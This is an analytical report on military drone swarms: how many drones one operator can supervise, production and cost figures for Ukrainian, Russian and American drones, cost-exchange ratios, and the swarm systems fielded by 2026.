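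The first measurements of people commanding a real swarm on a complex urban mission came from DARPA's Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person can. This Adams is Julie A. Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, not Thomas K. Adams, who wrote about human space.

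The final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town that the US Army uses for training. A team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN brought small drones and wheeled robots that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The two commanders, who took turns, had both helped develop the system and normally used it for several hours a week, so their results are weak evidence of how an ordinary soldier would perform.

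Adams and colleagues collected data on 12 shifts. On four of them, rain forced the team into a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only simulated vehicles. On the other eight, the team had between 27 and 140 real vehicles and often added simulated ones, which the commander directed in the same way.

A single commander reached the "100" in the title only when simulated vehicles were counted. On 16 November one commander started with 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all. They were not all active at once, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies quickly put many vehicles out of action. The next day the same commander directed more than 100 vehicles at one time, but these were simulated. Two commanders shared the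 work on the shift with 140 real vehicles.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Most orders used preset plays, which the team called "tactics". One play sent drones to survey the outside of a building, and others sent vehicles to surround a place or explore an interior. The commander chose the play and the location. Software could then select suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Before each mission, the team had also combined plays into a plan with several phases, and the commander started parts of it with single signals.

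This kept the commander's effort almost constant for much of the mission. But the mission still needed safety spotters to watch the vehicles, people to change batteries, and someone else to run the computer that passed on the commander's orders.

### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated workload with sensors instead of relying only on what the commanders reported. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Software used these readings to estimate mental, physical, speech and hearing workload, then combined the estimates with a figure for visual workload to produce an overall score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

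The commanders crossed that threshold in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1 percent. The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently from dividing 377 by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The overload totaled about half an hour, spread unevenly across eight of the 12 shifts. During the first 35 minutes of 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, 16.2 percent of the estimates showed overload. The longest continuous period lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when communications kept failing.

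Vision is the weakest part of the measurement. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average value from an earlier model of a person supervising one large drone. Supervising a swarm through a headset is largely visual work, yet the score couldn't rise when the commander suddenly had more to look at. The noise meter also failed much of the time, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Stress probably raised some scores, because it increases heart rate and breathing even when a person is hardly moving. The 3.1 percent is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

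One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software's choice of vehicles could not be trusted. Once, this commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people nearby. A task that normally took one command then required a separate decision for each machine. If the automation behind a constant-effort interface fails, the operator suddenly has far too many machines to direct individually.

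Communication failures caused similar trouble. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, and the commander later said, "We were flying blind." In the high winds of 17 November, some of the older drones began falling out of the sky, and the commander couldn't order the rest back until the communication link was restored.

Tasks that needed several vehicles at the same place and time were also difficult. On the last shift, one commander tried to send five drones against a target that several had to reach together, but only one took off. One of the two commanders found that sharing the swarm made the work lighter, but the other found it heavier because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

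A decision with a low score can still be important. One commander said that starting the prepared plan took very little work but that a single wrong signal could have very negative consequences.

### What the commander did not have to judge

The targets at Fort Campbell were coded markers, similar to QR codes, that represented enemy fighters, civilians, explosives or information. When a vehicle's camera read a marker, the software looked up what it represented and triggered any required response. The vehicles then "attacked" by exchanging radio signals with the marker.

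The commander therefore never had to decide from a picture whether somebody was a fighter or a civilian. Nobody carried a farm tool that looked like a rifle, and no fighter tried to surrender. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that a system which had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload, and they expected even a few live video feeds to increase it. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use. Outdoors, the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact, while indoors the vehicles had no link at all.

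### When the number of machines changes

The fan-out formula also assumes a fixed number of machines, but in combat some will be shot down and others will arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such changes. They recruited 16 people online for the first study and 18 for the second. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a screen. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

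The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two from one clip to the next. The direction of the change had little effect on accuracy, but it did affect how hard the task felt. Compared with people who had seen the same number twice, those who had just seen a slightly smaller swarm tended to rate the workload as equal or lower, and those who had just seen a slightly larger swarm tended to rate it as equal or higher. Hunt and colleagues interpreted this as workload that lingers after a more demanding clip.

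A simpler explanation may be that people give a rating close to their last one when they hardly notice that the number has changed. That would produce the same pattern without any lingering strain.

The second study used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16. Changes of four had about the same effect as changes of two on how heavy the workload felt. With changes of eight or more, that effect disappeared, but accuracy began to fall. People did worse after a sudden increase than when the number had stayed the same, and slightly better after a sudden decrease. Several said that large increases made them feel stressed or panicked.

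Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move felt workload further from its usual level, but the differences shrank as the jumps grew. They still counted the prediction as supported, arguing that a large jump "resets" the operator and wipes out the effect of the previous clip. That claim differs from the original prediction and would need a new experiment to test it. The drop in accuracy after large increases is more useful to designers of control systems, though it comes from a small group and a very artificial task.

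Hunt and colleagues advise adding drones gradually where possible. An operator's own side could do this when launching drones, but it cannot control how many the enemy destroys at once. They also stressed that they had tested only monitoring. Software could easily report a missing drone, and a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### Completing a mission and judging an attack

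These experiments provide reasonable evidence about an operator's ability to complete a mission, which requires getting machines to the right places and keeping enough of them working. They provide very little evidence about a person's ability to judge whether an attack is lawful. That judgment requires deciding whether the target is a military one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

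None of these experiments measured how often people stopped an attack that they should have stopped. Every target in Olsen and Wood's maze was a correct one, and the participants in Hunt and colleagues' studies only had to name a colour. Cummings and Mitchell made their operators responsible for checking that each attack was appropriate, and let one group veto attacks, but they measured how long the drones waited. The closest evidence comes from Sycara and Lewis's rescue experiments, which counted false identifications. But a mistake there would have wasted some of a rescue team's time, while a mistaken attack cannot be undone.

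The same drones can have one fan-out for flying and another for judging targets. The drones in the first example need 30 seconds of help every 10 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 21. Suppose each also finds a possible target after two minutes of searching, and a person needs one minute to judge it. The fan-out for judging targets is then 120 ÷ 60 + 1 = 3. Plays and scale-independent displays can greatly raise the fan-out for flying but not the one for judging targets, because each target still needs its own decision.

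If the 21 drones kept searching without waiting for an answer, they would find more than ten possible targets a minute, but an operator who did nothing else could judge only one a minute. Workload sensors would give no warning about the rest, because targets the operator never looks at don't add to the workload.

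## How small drones became cheap and numerous, 2014 to 2026

An army needs one operator to supervise 21 drones only if it has far more drones than people to fly them. In 2014 the American armed forces were instead moving towards fewer, more expensive aircraft.

### The case for numbers

Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, had noticed by the early 1980s that the price of a combat aircraft rose about fourfold every ten years, much faster than the defence budget. He joked that by 2054 the entire budget would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and the Navy would have to share. This became known as Augustine's law. Scharre (2015), in *Unleash the Swarm*, argued that the problem had already arrived. From 2001 to 2008 the Air Force's budget, excluding war spending, grew by 27 percent after inflation while the number of US military aircraft fell by 20 percent, so the budget per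 aircraft rose by roughly 59 percent. Budgets also pay for people and fuel, so this figure is only a rough guide to aircraft prices.

T. X. Hammes, a defence researcher who had served 30 years in the Marine Corps, called in 2014 for weapons that were "small, many, and smart". Hammes (2016), in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, used the battleship as a warning. Between the world wars, navies nearly tripled the weight of their battleships and doubled the range of the guns. Carrier aircraft received much less money, yet by mid-1942 they had made the battleship almost irrelevant. Hammes concluded that heavy spending buys only small improvements in a mature weapon, and that many cheap, smart weapons may overwhelm a few excellent ones. He acknowledged that the change had taken almost 20 years and that the early spending on battleships had been correct, so a government can't use the comparison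 to decide when to switch.

Hammes expected 3D printing to make it possible to produce drones in large numbers. Researchers at the University of Virginia could print a drone in a day and add an Android phone to guide it, for a total of $2,500. With printers a hundred times faster, a factory with 100 of them could make 10,000 drones a day. But a printer mainly makes the body, and Hammes reported that researchers in England had built a simple prototype body for about $9. Faster printing would barely lower the price of a drone if nearly all the money goes on other parts.

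Hammes and Scharre differed on who would control so many drones. Hammes expected the drones to find their targets by themselves, which would make them immune to jamming and remove the need for pilots. People would still have to load and launch them, but he cited a Chinese truck that carries 18 large drones and has a crew of two. His companion article, *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance* (2016), adds that launching thousands at a time would take careful planning and special equipment. Scharre thought that flying each cheap drone by remote control would require too many people, and wanted groups of drones that cooperate under one commander. Drones became numerous before they cooperated in this way, and nearly every one had a pilot.

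### Why prices fell

A quadcopter steers by changing the speed of its four motors, so it needs no rudder, wing flaps or gearbox, and its frame can be a few flat pieces of carbon fibre bolted together. Mass production for phones had already made the motion sensors cheap. Cameras, radios and flight computers came from hobby racing drones. Many of these parts are interchangeable, so one motor factory can supply dozens of drone makers, and a drone maker can change suppliers when a price rises.

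Manufacturers also improve with practice. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how each doubling of the total number built cut the cost of an aircraft by about the same share. This relationship is the learning curve:

unit cost = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

Here r is the share saved with each doubling, and n is the number of times total output has doubled since the start.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, a plan to buy cheap one-way attack drones in four rounds, is an example. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the first round would supply 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. Prices would then fall to $2,300 for a round of 150,000, and the programme would buy about 340,000 in all. Total output would grow 11.3 times from the first 30,000, which is 3.5 doublings. If r is 20 percent, the formula gives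 $5,000 × 0.8^3.5, or about $2,290. The planners were in effect counting on the price falling 20 percent with every doubling, roughly what Wright had found for the labour in an aircraft.

The plan would also reduce the number of suppliers from 12 to five. An average supplier would make 2,500 drones in the first round and 30,000 in the last, a twelvefold rise, while the total per round would grow only fivefold. Since a firm learns mostly from its own production, this should help lower costs, but it would also leave the army dependent on fewer firms.

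A learning curve describes how costs fall but doesn't explain why, and the fall cannot continue for ever, because practice doesn't make copper or lithium cheaper. In Ukraine, prices of locally made motors, frames and propellers fell by about half in two years, according to an article reposted on the blog Isegoria as *“All-Ukrainian” FPV drones?*. The article attributes the fall partly to competition, time and volume. If costs fall by 20 percent each time total output doubles, they halve after about three doublings, when total output is eight times as large. That much growth is plausible for an industry that started from very little, but competition could have produced the same fall in prices by squeezing profits.

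### The price of automatic guidance

vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, roughly $230 to $820, for a Ukrainian FPV drone with 10-inch propellers. The configuration makes most of the difference.

Some of these drones can steer themselves at the end of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the video, and a small computer takes over once the onboard camera locks on. In September 2025 the Ukrainian firm Vyriy priced such a drone at 18,500 hryvnias. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) converts this to $382, but the exchange rate elsewhere in the same article gives $448, the figure DroneXL (2026) also uses. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists another guided model at $480 and notes that similar drones without guidance mostly cost about the same.

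The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to RBC-Ukraine, which is 11 to 22 percent of the price of a $448 drone. The company says the module multiplies successful hits by two to four. If a $400 drone without guidance hits its target one time in five, each hit costs $2,000. A $448 drone that hits twice as often lowers this to $1,120. DroneXL calculated a saving of roughly 40 to 70 percent across the company's range of figures. The size of the saving is uncertain because, as Defence Matters points out, nobody has published independent test data. But even a much smaller improvement, from one hit in five to one in four, would pay for the module.

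Guidance also lets a drone continue its attack after losing its radio link. The model that Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes can fly the last 500 to 1,000 metres without one. At its top speed of 80 kilometres an hour, it covers a kilometre in 45 seconds, and if the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack during that time.

### How many Ukraine and Russia make

Most production figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate their own strength and, when asking allies for help, the enemy's. All the figures for Russian production below come from Ukrainian officials.

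| Year | Ukraine | Russia, according to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2.2 million drones of all kinds; roughly 1.2 million FPV drones supplied to the forces | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | Over 4 million of all kinds; 3 million FPV drones supplied | About 4 million FPV drones |
| 2026 | Over 7 million planned in April; 10 million a year claimed in July; 8 to 9 million FPV drones estimated in November | 7.3 million FPV drones planned |

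The total for 2024 is an estimate by the Polish research centre OSW (2025). *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reported the defence minister's claim of 3 million, almost two and a half times as many as the year before. The defence ministry's figures for all drones in 2025 and its April plan come from *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported the president's July claim and a new target of 20 million. The November estimate comes from an RBC-Ukraine (2026) interview with Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament.

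*Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who said, based on military intelligence, that Russia planned to make 7.3 million drones in 2026. Ukraine's General Staff told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that this was 3 million more than Russia made the previous year, which implies about 4 million in 2025.

Some official figures are for production capacity, not output. In June 2025 President Zelensky said that Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money, according to Janes. Ukraine made about half that many in 2025, by the ministry's count.

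Figures for 2026 are also hard to reconcile. In October the defence ministry's purchasing agency said its FPV contracts for the year were already 54 percent above the 2025 total and deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times (UA.News, *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%*, 2026). The agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, so a 54 percent increase gives 3.7 million, while multiplying by 3.7 gives nearly 9 million, close to Firsov's estimate. The statement doesn't make clear which periods the delivery comparison covers. Military units and volunteers also buy drones, so total output is probably well above 3.7 million, but the figure of 8 to 9 million FPV drones is one soldier's estimate.

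Even the lower numbers are close to what Hammes imagined. His 10,000 drones a day is 3.65 million a year, and Ukraine's forces received over 8,000 FPV drones a day in 2025. Ukraine's drones came from a large industry rather than one small factory full of printers. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine counts more than 160 companies making FPV drones. SkyFall, one of the biggest, makes a drone every 23 seconds and 123,000 a month, its British partner Skycutter told Axios (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). Those two figures agree only roughly, since a drone every 23 seconds around the clock is about 113,000 in a 30-day month.

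Hammes also predicted that large numbers of drones would favour the defender, and so far they have. Firsov said that Russian assault groups, which had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war, had shrunk to between two and four because drones can find and catch almost anyone. The Straits Times also credits the large number of FPV drones with keeping Russian gains small, but suggests that swarms could help attackers instead by concentrating firepower quickly.

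### What the American programme has delivered

The Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) describes its Drone Dominance program as a $1.1 billion advance market commitment. The department announces quantities and fixed prices in advance, and soldiers test the competing drones in events called Gauntlets. Firms whose drones do well receive orders at those prices. Manufacturers therefore know how large the market will be before they invest in a production line.

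The programme's goals have become more modest. In testimony to the Senate, Owen West (2026), its senior adviser, spoke of buying over 200,000 drones by January 2028, down from the original 340,000. A preliminary schedule that DefenseScoop described put the last round at 150,000 drones for $345 million, or $2,300 each. By June 2026 the Department of War was aiming for about $3,000 each.

In the same month the department said it had ordered 30,000 drones, but the programme's public tracker showed 20,000 ordered, fewer than 3,000 shipped and 1,040 formally accepted, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes the entire gap in orders to one winning firm that had not yet received a contract. One contract could not account for a gap of 10,000, because individual contracts covered 1,500 to 3,000 drones, as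 Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*.

By 25 August the tracker showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered, or 60 percent. The firms had four and a half months to deliver, but after more than five months only three of the 11 had finished, and inspectors hadn't yet accepted any drones from one of those three. The deliveries equal little more than three days of SkyFall's claimed output. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported a plan in September to buy about 60,000 more, and the awards followed that autumn (Defense Daily, *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge*, 2026).

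American drones also cost much more. In a separate purchase, the Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 FPV drones, or about $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. That is nearly five times the price of Vyriy's guided drone, though equipment and contract terms differ.

### The cost of stopping a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spends to make it:

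ratio = (price per shot × shots per drone destroyed) ÷ price of the attacking drone

A ratio above 1 means the defender is spending more than the attacker. An April 2026 Fortune headline compared $1 million missiles with $20,000 drones, a ratio of 50 if every missile hits. The drone's price is uncertain. razomua.media's *Cost as a Strategic Tool* puts the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, at $40,000 to $70,000. At those prices the ratio is between 14 and 25, so the defender is still spending far more.

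Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones, which chase and hit attacking drones. One of them, the P1-Sun, has a stated starting price of $1,000. The table uses an assumed success rate of 50% for both these interceptors and bursts from an anti-aircraft gun. Ammunition prices vary widely, so the $2,000 cost of a burst is also an assumption.

A microwave weapon disables electronics with a beam of radio energy. The electricity costs very little (the British government estimated 10 pence a shot for one such weapon), but the equipment is expensive. In 2023 the US Army agreed to pay about $66 million for four prototypes, or $16.5 million each. The last row divides that price by 1,000 drones destroyed.

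| Defence | Cost per drone destroyed | Ratio against a $20,000 long-range drone | Ratio against a $450 FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | $1,000,000 | 50 | 2,200 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,000 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Gun | $4,000 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Microwave weapon | $16,500 | 0.8 | 37 |

Cheap interceptors reverse the cost ratio between defence and attack for long-range drones, but not for FPV drones, which cost less than almost anything that could shoot them down. The microwave weapon would have to destroy nearly 37,000 FPV drones before their combined price matched its own. It can hit several at once, so its cost per drone destroyed would fall quickly under a mass attack if it was in the right place.

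This cost ratio leaves out the value of the target. A million-dollar missile is good value if it stops a $20,000 drone from hitting a power station. The ratio matters more in a long war, when the side with the worse ratio may run out of money or missiles first. The ratio also leaves out the cost of radars and crews. The P1-Sun flies only 23 kilometres, so protecting a large country takes many launch teams.

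The Pentagon says its own cheap systems are "flipping the battlefield cost-exchange ratio" in America's favour. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) carries the announcement, which covers $782 million of equipment for American forces in the Middle East. More than 24,000 of the 25,000 items are defences against drones. The announcement doesn't include the price per shot or the number of drones destroyed, which are both needed to support the claim.

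### What each strike really costs

Most FPV drones miss or never reach a target. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence minister claimed 819,737 successful strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, all confirmed on video. Ukraine's forces received 3 million FPV drones that year. If FPV drones had made all of those strikes, there would have been one strike for every 3.7 drones supplied, or about $1,640 per strike at $448 a drone. Bombers, which can return and attack again, made some of the strikes, so the real cost per FPV strike was probably higher. But some FPV drones were still in storage at the end of the year, which would lower it. The count may also be too high, because Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes and can spend them on equipment.

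Jamming accounts for many of the losses. Tech Times reported that it made radio-controlled drones lose control at the first Gauntlet. Skycutter's winning drone kept flying because it trailed up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre, which carried its commands and video. Fibre adds weight and an unpredictable expense, and it can snag or break. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) describes sharp swings in the price of key components, which forced Ukraine's defence ministry to change how it buys these drones.

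Fibre-optic cables and automatic guidance both defeat jamming, but they have opposite effects on human control. A cable keeps the pilot connected until impact, unless it breaks, and occupies them for the whole flight. Automatic guidance lets the pilot move on to the next drone before the first one hits.

Batteries limit how far a cheap drone can go. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes covers 20 kilometres, and a heavier load shortens the flight. Only 24 percent of the drones at the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres. Six months later, all 11 models that soldiers tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, according to Harper. The results suggest quick progress, though they aren't directly comparable because not every model took part in the long-distance test. TechRadar reported a record of 68 miles (about 109 kilometres) for a Ukrainian FPV drone costing about $500.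 Most pilots still have to work close to the front, where the enemy's drones can reach them.

The low prices also depend on China. Roblin explained that Ukraine and Russia both build their drones largely from mass-produced Chinese components, which American law bars the US military from using. He thought a shortage of permitted motors, batteries, sensors and chips was the likely reason for the late deliveries. SkyFall had to redesign its drone without Chinese parts before Skycutter could enter it in the American competition. Ukraine is supporting local parts makers, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* still calls China a critical supplier. The $450 price therefore holds only while China keeps selling parts. An army that could not buy them would pay closer to the Marine Corps price, at least until factories elsewhere had gained enough experience to lower their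 costs.

### Crews become the scarce resource

A factory can make a drone in 23 seconds, but a good pilot takes much longer to train. The soldiers at the first Gauntlet had only two hours' training on each model. That may be enough to learn new controls on a test range, but a pilot in combat must also find targets, plan a route around hills and jammers, and stay alive. Killing drone crews is now one of the main jobs of Ukraine's medium-range drones, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's October statement.

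Russia apparently expects to need more people as it builds more drones. Ukrinform's *Syrskyi: Russia produces over 400 long-range drones daily* reports Syrskyi's claim that Russia's drone forces had 80,000 members and would grow to 165,500 in 2026 and almost 210,000 by 2030. According to the Ukrainian figures, Russia planned to increase its FPV production by about 80 percent in 2026 and its drone forces by 107 percent. The comparison is rough, because many of these people don't fly FPV drones and other units have their own pilots, but these figures don't suggest that cheap drones were replacing soldiers.

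The demand for people follows from three numbers:

people on duty = drones used per day ÷ drones per crew per day × people per crew

An army that used 10 million drones a year, the output Zelensky claimed in July 2026, would use about 27,400 a day. If each crew of six used five drones a day, the army would need about 5,480 crews, or 33,000 people on duty every day, not counting those resting, training or wounded. At Zelensky's target of 20 million drones a year, it would need about 66,000 people on duty.

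The crew may still cost less than the drones it uses. If a six-person crew costs $500 a day in pay and supplies, the five drones it uses that day cost more than four times as much, at $2,250. Ukraine can buy another million drones if an ally pays for them, but money alone won't get it another 33,000 soldiers. Scharre's argument that a pilot for every drone would cost too much is therefore stronger as a point about the number of people needed than about their wages.

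Armies with plenty of drones therefore have a strong reason to let one crew use many at once. If each crew could handle ten drones in the time it now spends on one, the 20 million drones would need only 6,600 people on duty instead of 66,000. That assumes the crew can also judge ten targets in that time. If judging targets limits each crew to three drones, the fan-out in the earlier example, the army would still need 22,000 people.

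## Swarms in tests and in combat, 2015 to 2026

An army short of drone crews wants each crew to handle several drones at once. In 2015, researchers showed that one person could oversee 50 drones in flight. By late 2026, the best-documented combat groups under one operator still had only three to eight drones.

### American tests and Gaza, 2015 to 2021

In August 2015 a team at the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 small fixed-wing drones together under one operator. The drones exchanged data by radio, and some followed others in simple manoeuvres. They carried no weapons and had no targets to find. The researchers published a technical paper about the flight, so it is one of the better-documented cases.

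In October 2016 three Navy fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. A Perdix has a wingspan of about 30 centimetres and weighs around 300 grams. Operators on the ground gave the group an objective, such as a place to fly to or a ring to form, and the drones settled among themselves which went where. The group had no leader, so the others could close the gap when a drone dropped out. The Pentagon announced the test in January 2017 and released video, but published little about how hard the operators had to work. Like the drones in the 2015 flight, these were unarmed.

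In Gaza in 2021, the Israeli army used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm, to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. Press reports that summer described more than 30 missions but did not give the number of drones. How the drones communicated is also unclear. They may have divided the search among themselves, or soldiers may have flown several drones and watched them on a shared display.

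### Swarmer

Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine and now listed on Nasdaq, makes software that lets drones of different types work as a group. In a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, a senior Ukrainian officer explained how one unit used the software. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288* reproduces much of that report.

A common operation sends one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers against a Russian trench. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage when they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then decide which will drop bombs and when. If one runs low on battery, the others adjust. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's founder, said in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that the drones can also film the damage afterwards, which a supervisor otherwise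 has to arrange separately.

The officer typically used three drones and said others had used as many as eight. Swarmer had tested 25 and was preparing to test more than 100.

Who chooses the target is less clear. Kupriienko said the user sets the target and "the drones do the rest", and the company said that a person ultimately decides whether to fire. The officer's account fits this if the operator sees the trench on video before giving the command. But it also fits an operator who gives the command in advance, to cover whatever the drones find in the zone. In that case, a person has approved a search without approving an attack on a particular trench.

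Alex Fink, Swarmer's chief executive in 2026, described two ways of operating a swarm in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). In both, several drones deploy to an area by themselves. Pilots then either carry out the attacks manually or select targets and let the drones attack. Fink said that the technology could not yet be trusted to judge whether a target matters, and that people should keep making that decision. This is a clear statement of company policy, but Swarmer sells the technology, and no outside observer has described what operators do under pressure.

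Reports also differ on when Ukrainian forces first used the software in combat. Swarmer gives April 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that they had first used it around a year earlier, to lay mines. These may be the same early missions, since "around a year" is imprecise. The Straits Times dates the first reported success to September 2025, but that date probably reflects the publicity, since the Journal's story appeared that month.

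It is less certain how widely Ukraine uses the software. Kryzhanivska (2025), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, noted that some specialist outlets described tests and isolated cases while others wrote of regular use. Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations by September 2025, and Swarmer (2026) put the total since April 2024 at more than 100,000. The officer's unit, however, had used the software a little over a hundred times. At about a hundred operations per unit, 70,000 operations would require about 700 units.

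Some units may fly far more missions than that one. The company may also be counting missions in which its software helped a single drone, since it describes the missions as "supported" by its autonomy software, not as swarm attacks. Ukrainian officials were much more cautious. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who directs the defence ministry's AI centre, said drone swarms were in a test phase, and Andriy Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said the projects were not yet large-scale. Swarmer's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $25,554, about the price of 57 guided FPV drones. This suggests that few customers were paying for its software, though use could still have been heavy, since a start-up may give software away to frontline units to learn from their flights.

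### Why larger groups are difficult

At one stage Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. This problem grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose n drones share one radio channel. Each sends one position update, and every other drone repeats it once so that it reaches the far side of the group. Each update then takes n transmissions, so all n updates take n².

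If a transmission takes a thousandth of a second, three drones complete a round of updates in 0.009 seconds and 25 drones in about 0.6 seconds. A hundred drones need ten seconds. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers more than 200 metres in that time, so the first update is useless for avoiding a collision by the time the last one arrives.

Engineers can reduce message traffic between drones by letting only a few drones repeat messages, or by having each drone send updates only to its near neighbours. But The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because the networks are hard to scale up.

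Mixing different types of drone makes it harder still, because they fly at different speeds and carry different sensors and loads. Kryzhanivska suggests starting with groups of a single type. The combat groups she describes had three to eight drones. She also reports that in February 2025 up to 690 units could connect at once to Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield-information system that Swarmer's software works with, but this doesn't mean that anyone could fly 690 drones as a group.

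### Pasika's waiting drones

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, takes a simpler approach with its Pasika ("apiary") system, which handles navigation and communications for FPV drones. The drones stay in radio contact while they circle and wait for the operator, who still identifies and assigns every target.

An operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, told The Straits Times that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. The advantage comes largely from saving travel time. If the front is 8 kilometres away and a drone flies at 80 kilometres an hour, each trip takes six minutes, so a pilot who flies five drones one after another makes the fifth attack after half an hour. If all five are already circling there and each attack takes a minute to direct, the pilot finishes in five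 minutes.

The advantage is brief because a drone with a 15-minute battery has only nine minutes left when it arrives. The operator must then find a target for it, recall it or lose it. Samosud's praise is evidence that soldiers value the system, but The Straits Times doesn't report how many drones Samosud or anyone else controlled at once.

### Russia's V2U

Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, already had a basic way of sharing out targets. When an aircraft fires several, the first attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next, and so on. The V2U's coloured wings give a group of cheap drones a similar order of attack. Each drone can look for the colours ahead of it with its camera, so the group does not need a radio network like the one Swarmer's drones overloaded.

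Ukraine's military intelligence service published an examination of the V2U in 2025 and concluded that it can search for and select targets by itself. If so, people have less control over its choice of targets than they do with any Ukrainian system described by its maker. The service had wreckage to study, so its account of the hardware is fairly reliable, but wreckage is weaker evidence of how well the software recognises a target or how often Russian crews let it choose one. The service also has reason to emphasise the danger.

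It is not clear how many V2Us usually fly together, or whether anyone can call them back. The military analyst Kateryna Bondar, whom blue News quotes, concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "probably" used a fully autonomous uncrewed system in combat. That wording does not specify which system it was or how much it decided for itself.

### One pilot, five bombers, and a cargo fleet

*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in August that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, also assigns a single pilot to an entire raid by five bombers because it is short of manpower. Five drones per pilot is within the range that Swarmer's users had reported a year earlier.

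The other case is the cargo system that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in November. The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion that was one of the system's first regular users, doubled its number of deliveries within a month. The ministry credits the software but didn't publish the number of drones or pilots before and after, so the battalion may also have received more aircraft or flown shorter routes.

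Cargo delivery is a good first use of group control because the operator can check the drop-off point before takeoff, and a drone that fails loses its cargo but does not attack the wrong person. The system's success is therefore evidence that software can manage the flying, but it does not show how many attacks the same operator could judge.

### The American live-fire test

In January 2026 the US Department of War released a video from the Swarm Forge programme. It shows several FPV drones, reportedly three, hitting targets in quick succession. One operator controlled them with Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion. The operator only selects a target, and the software handles the rest of the attack.

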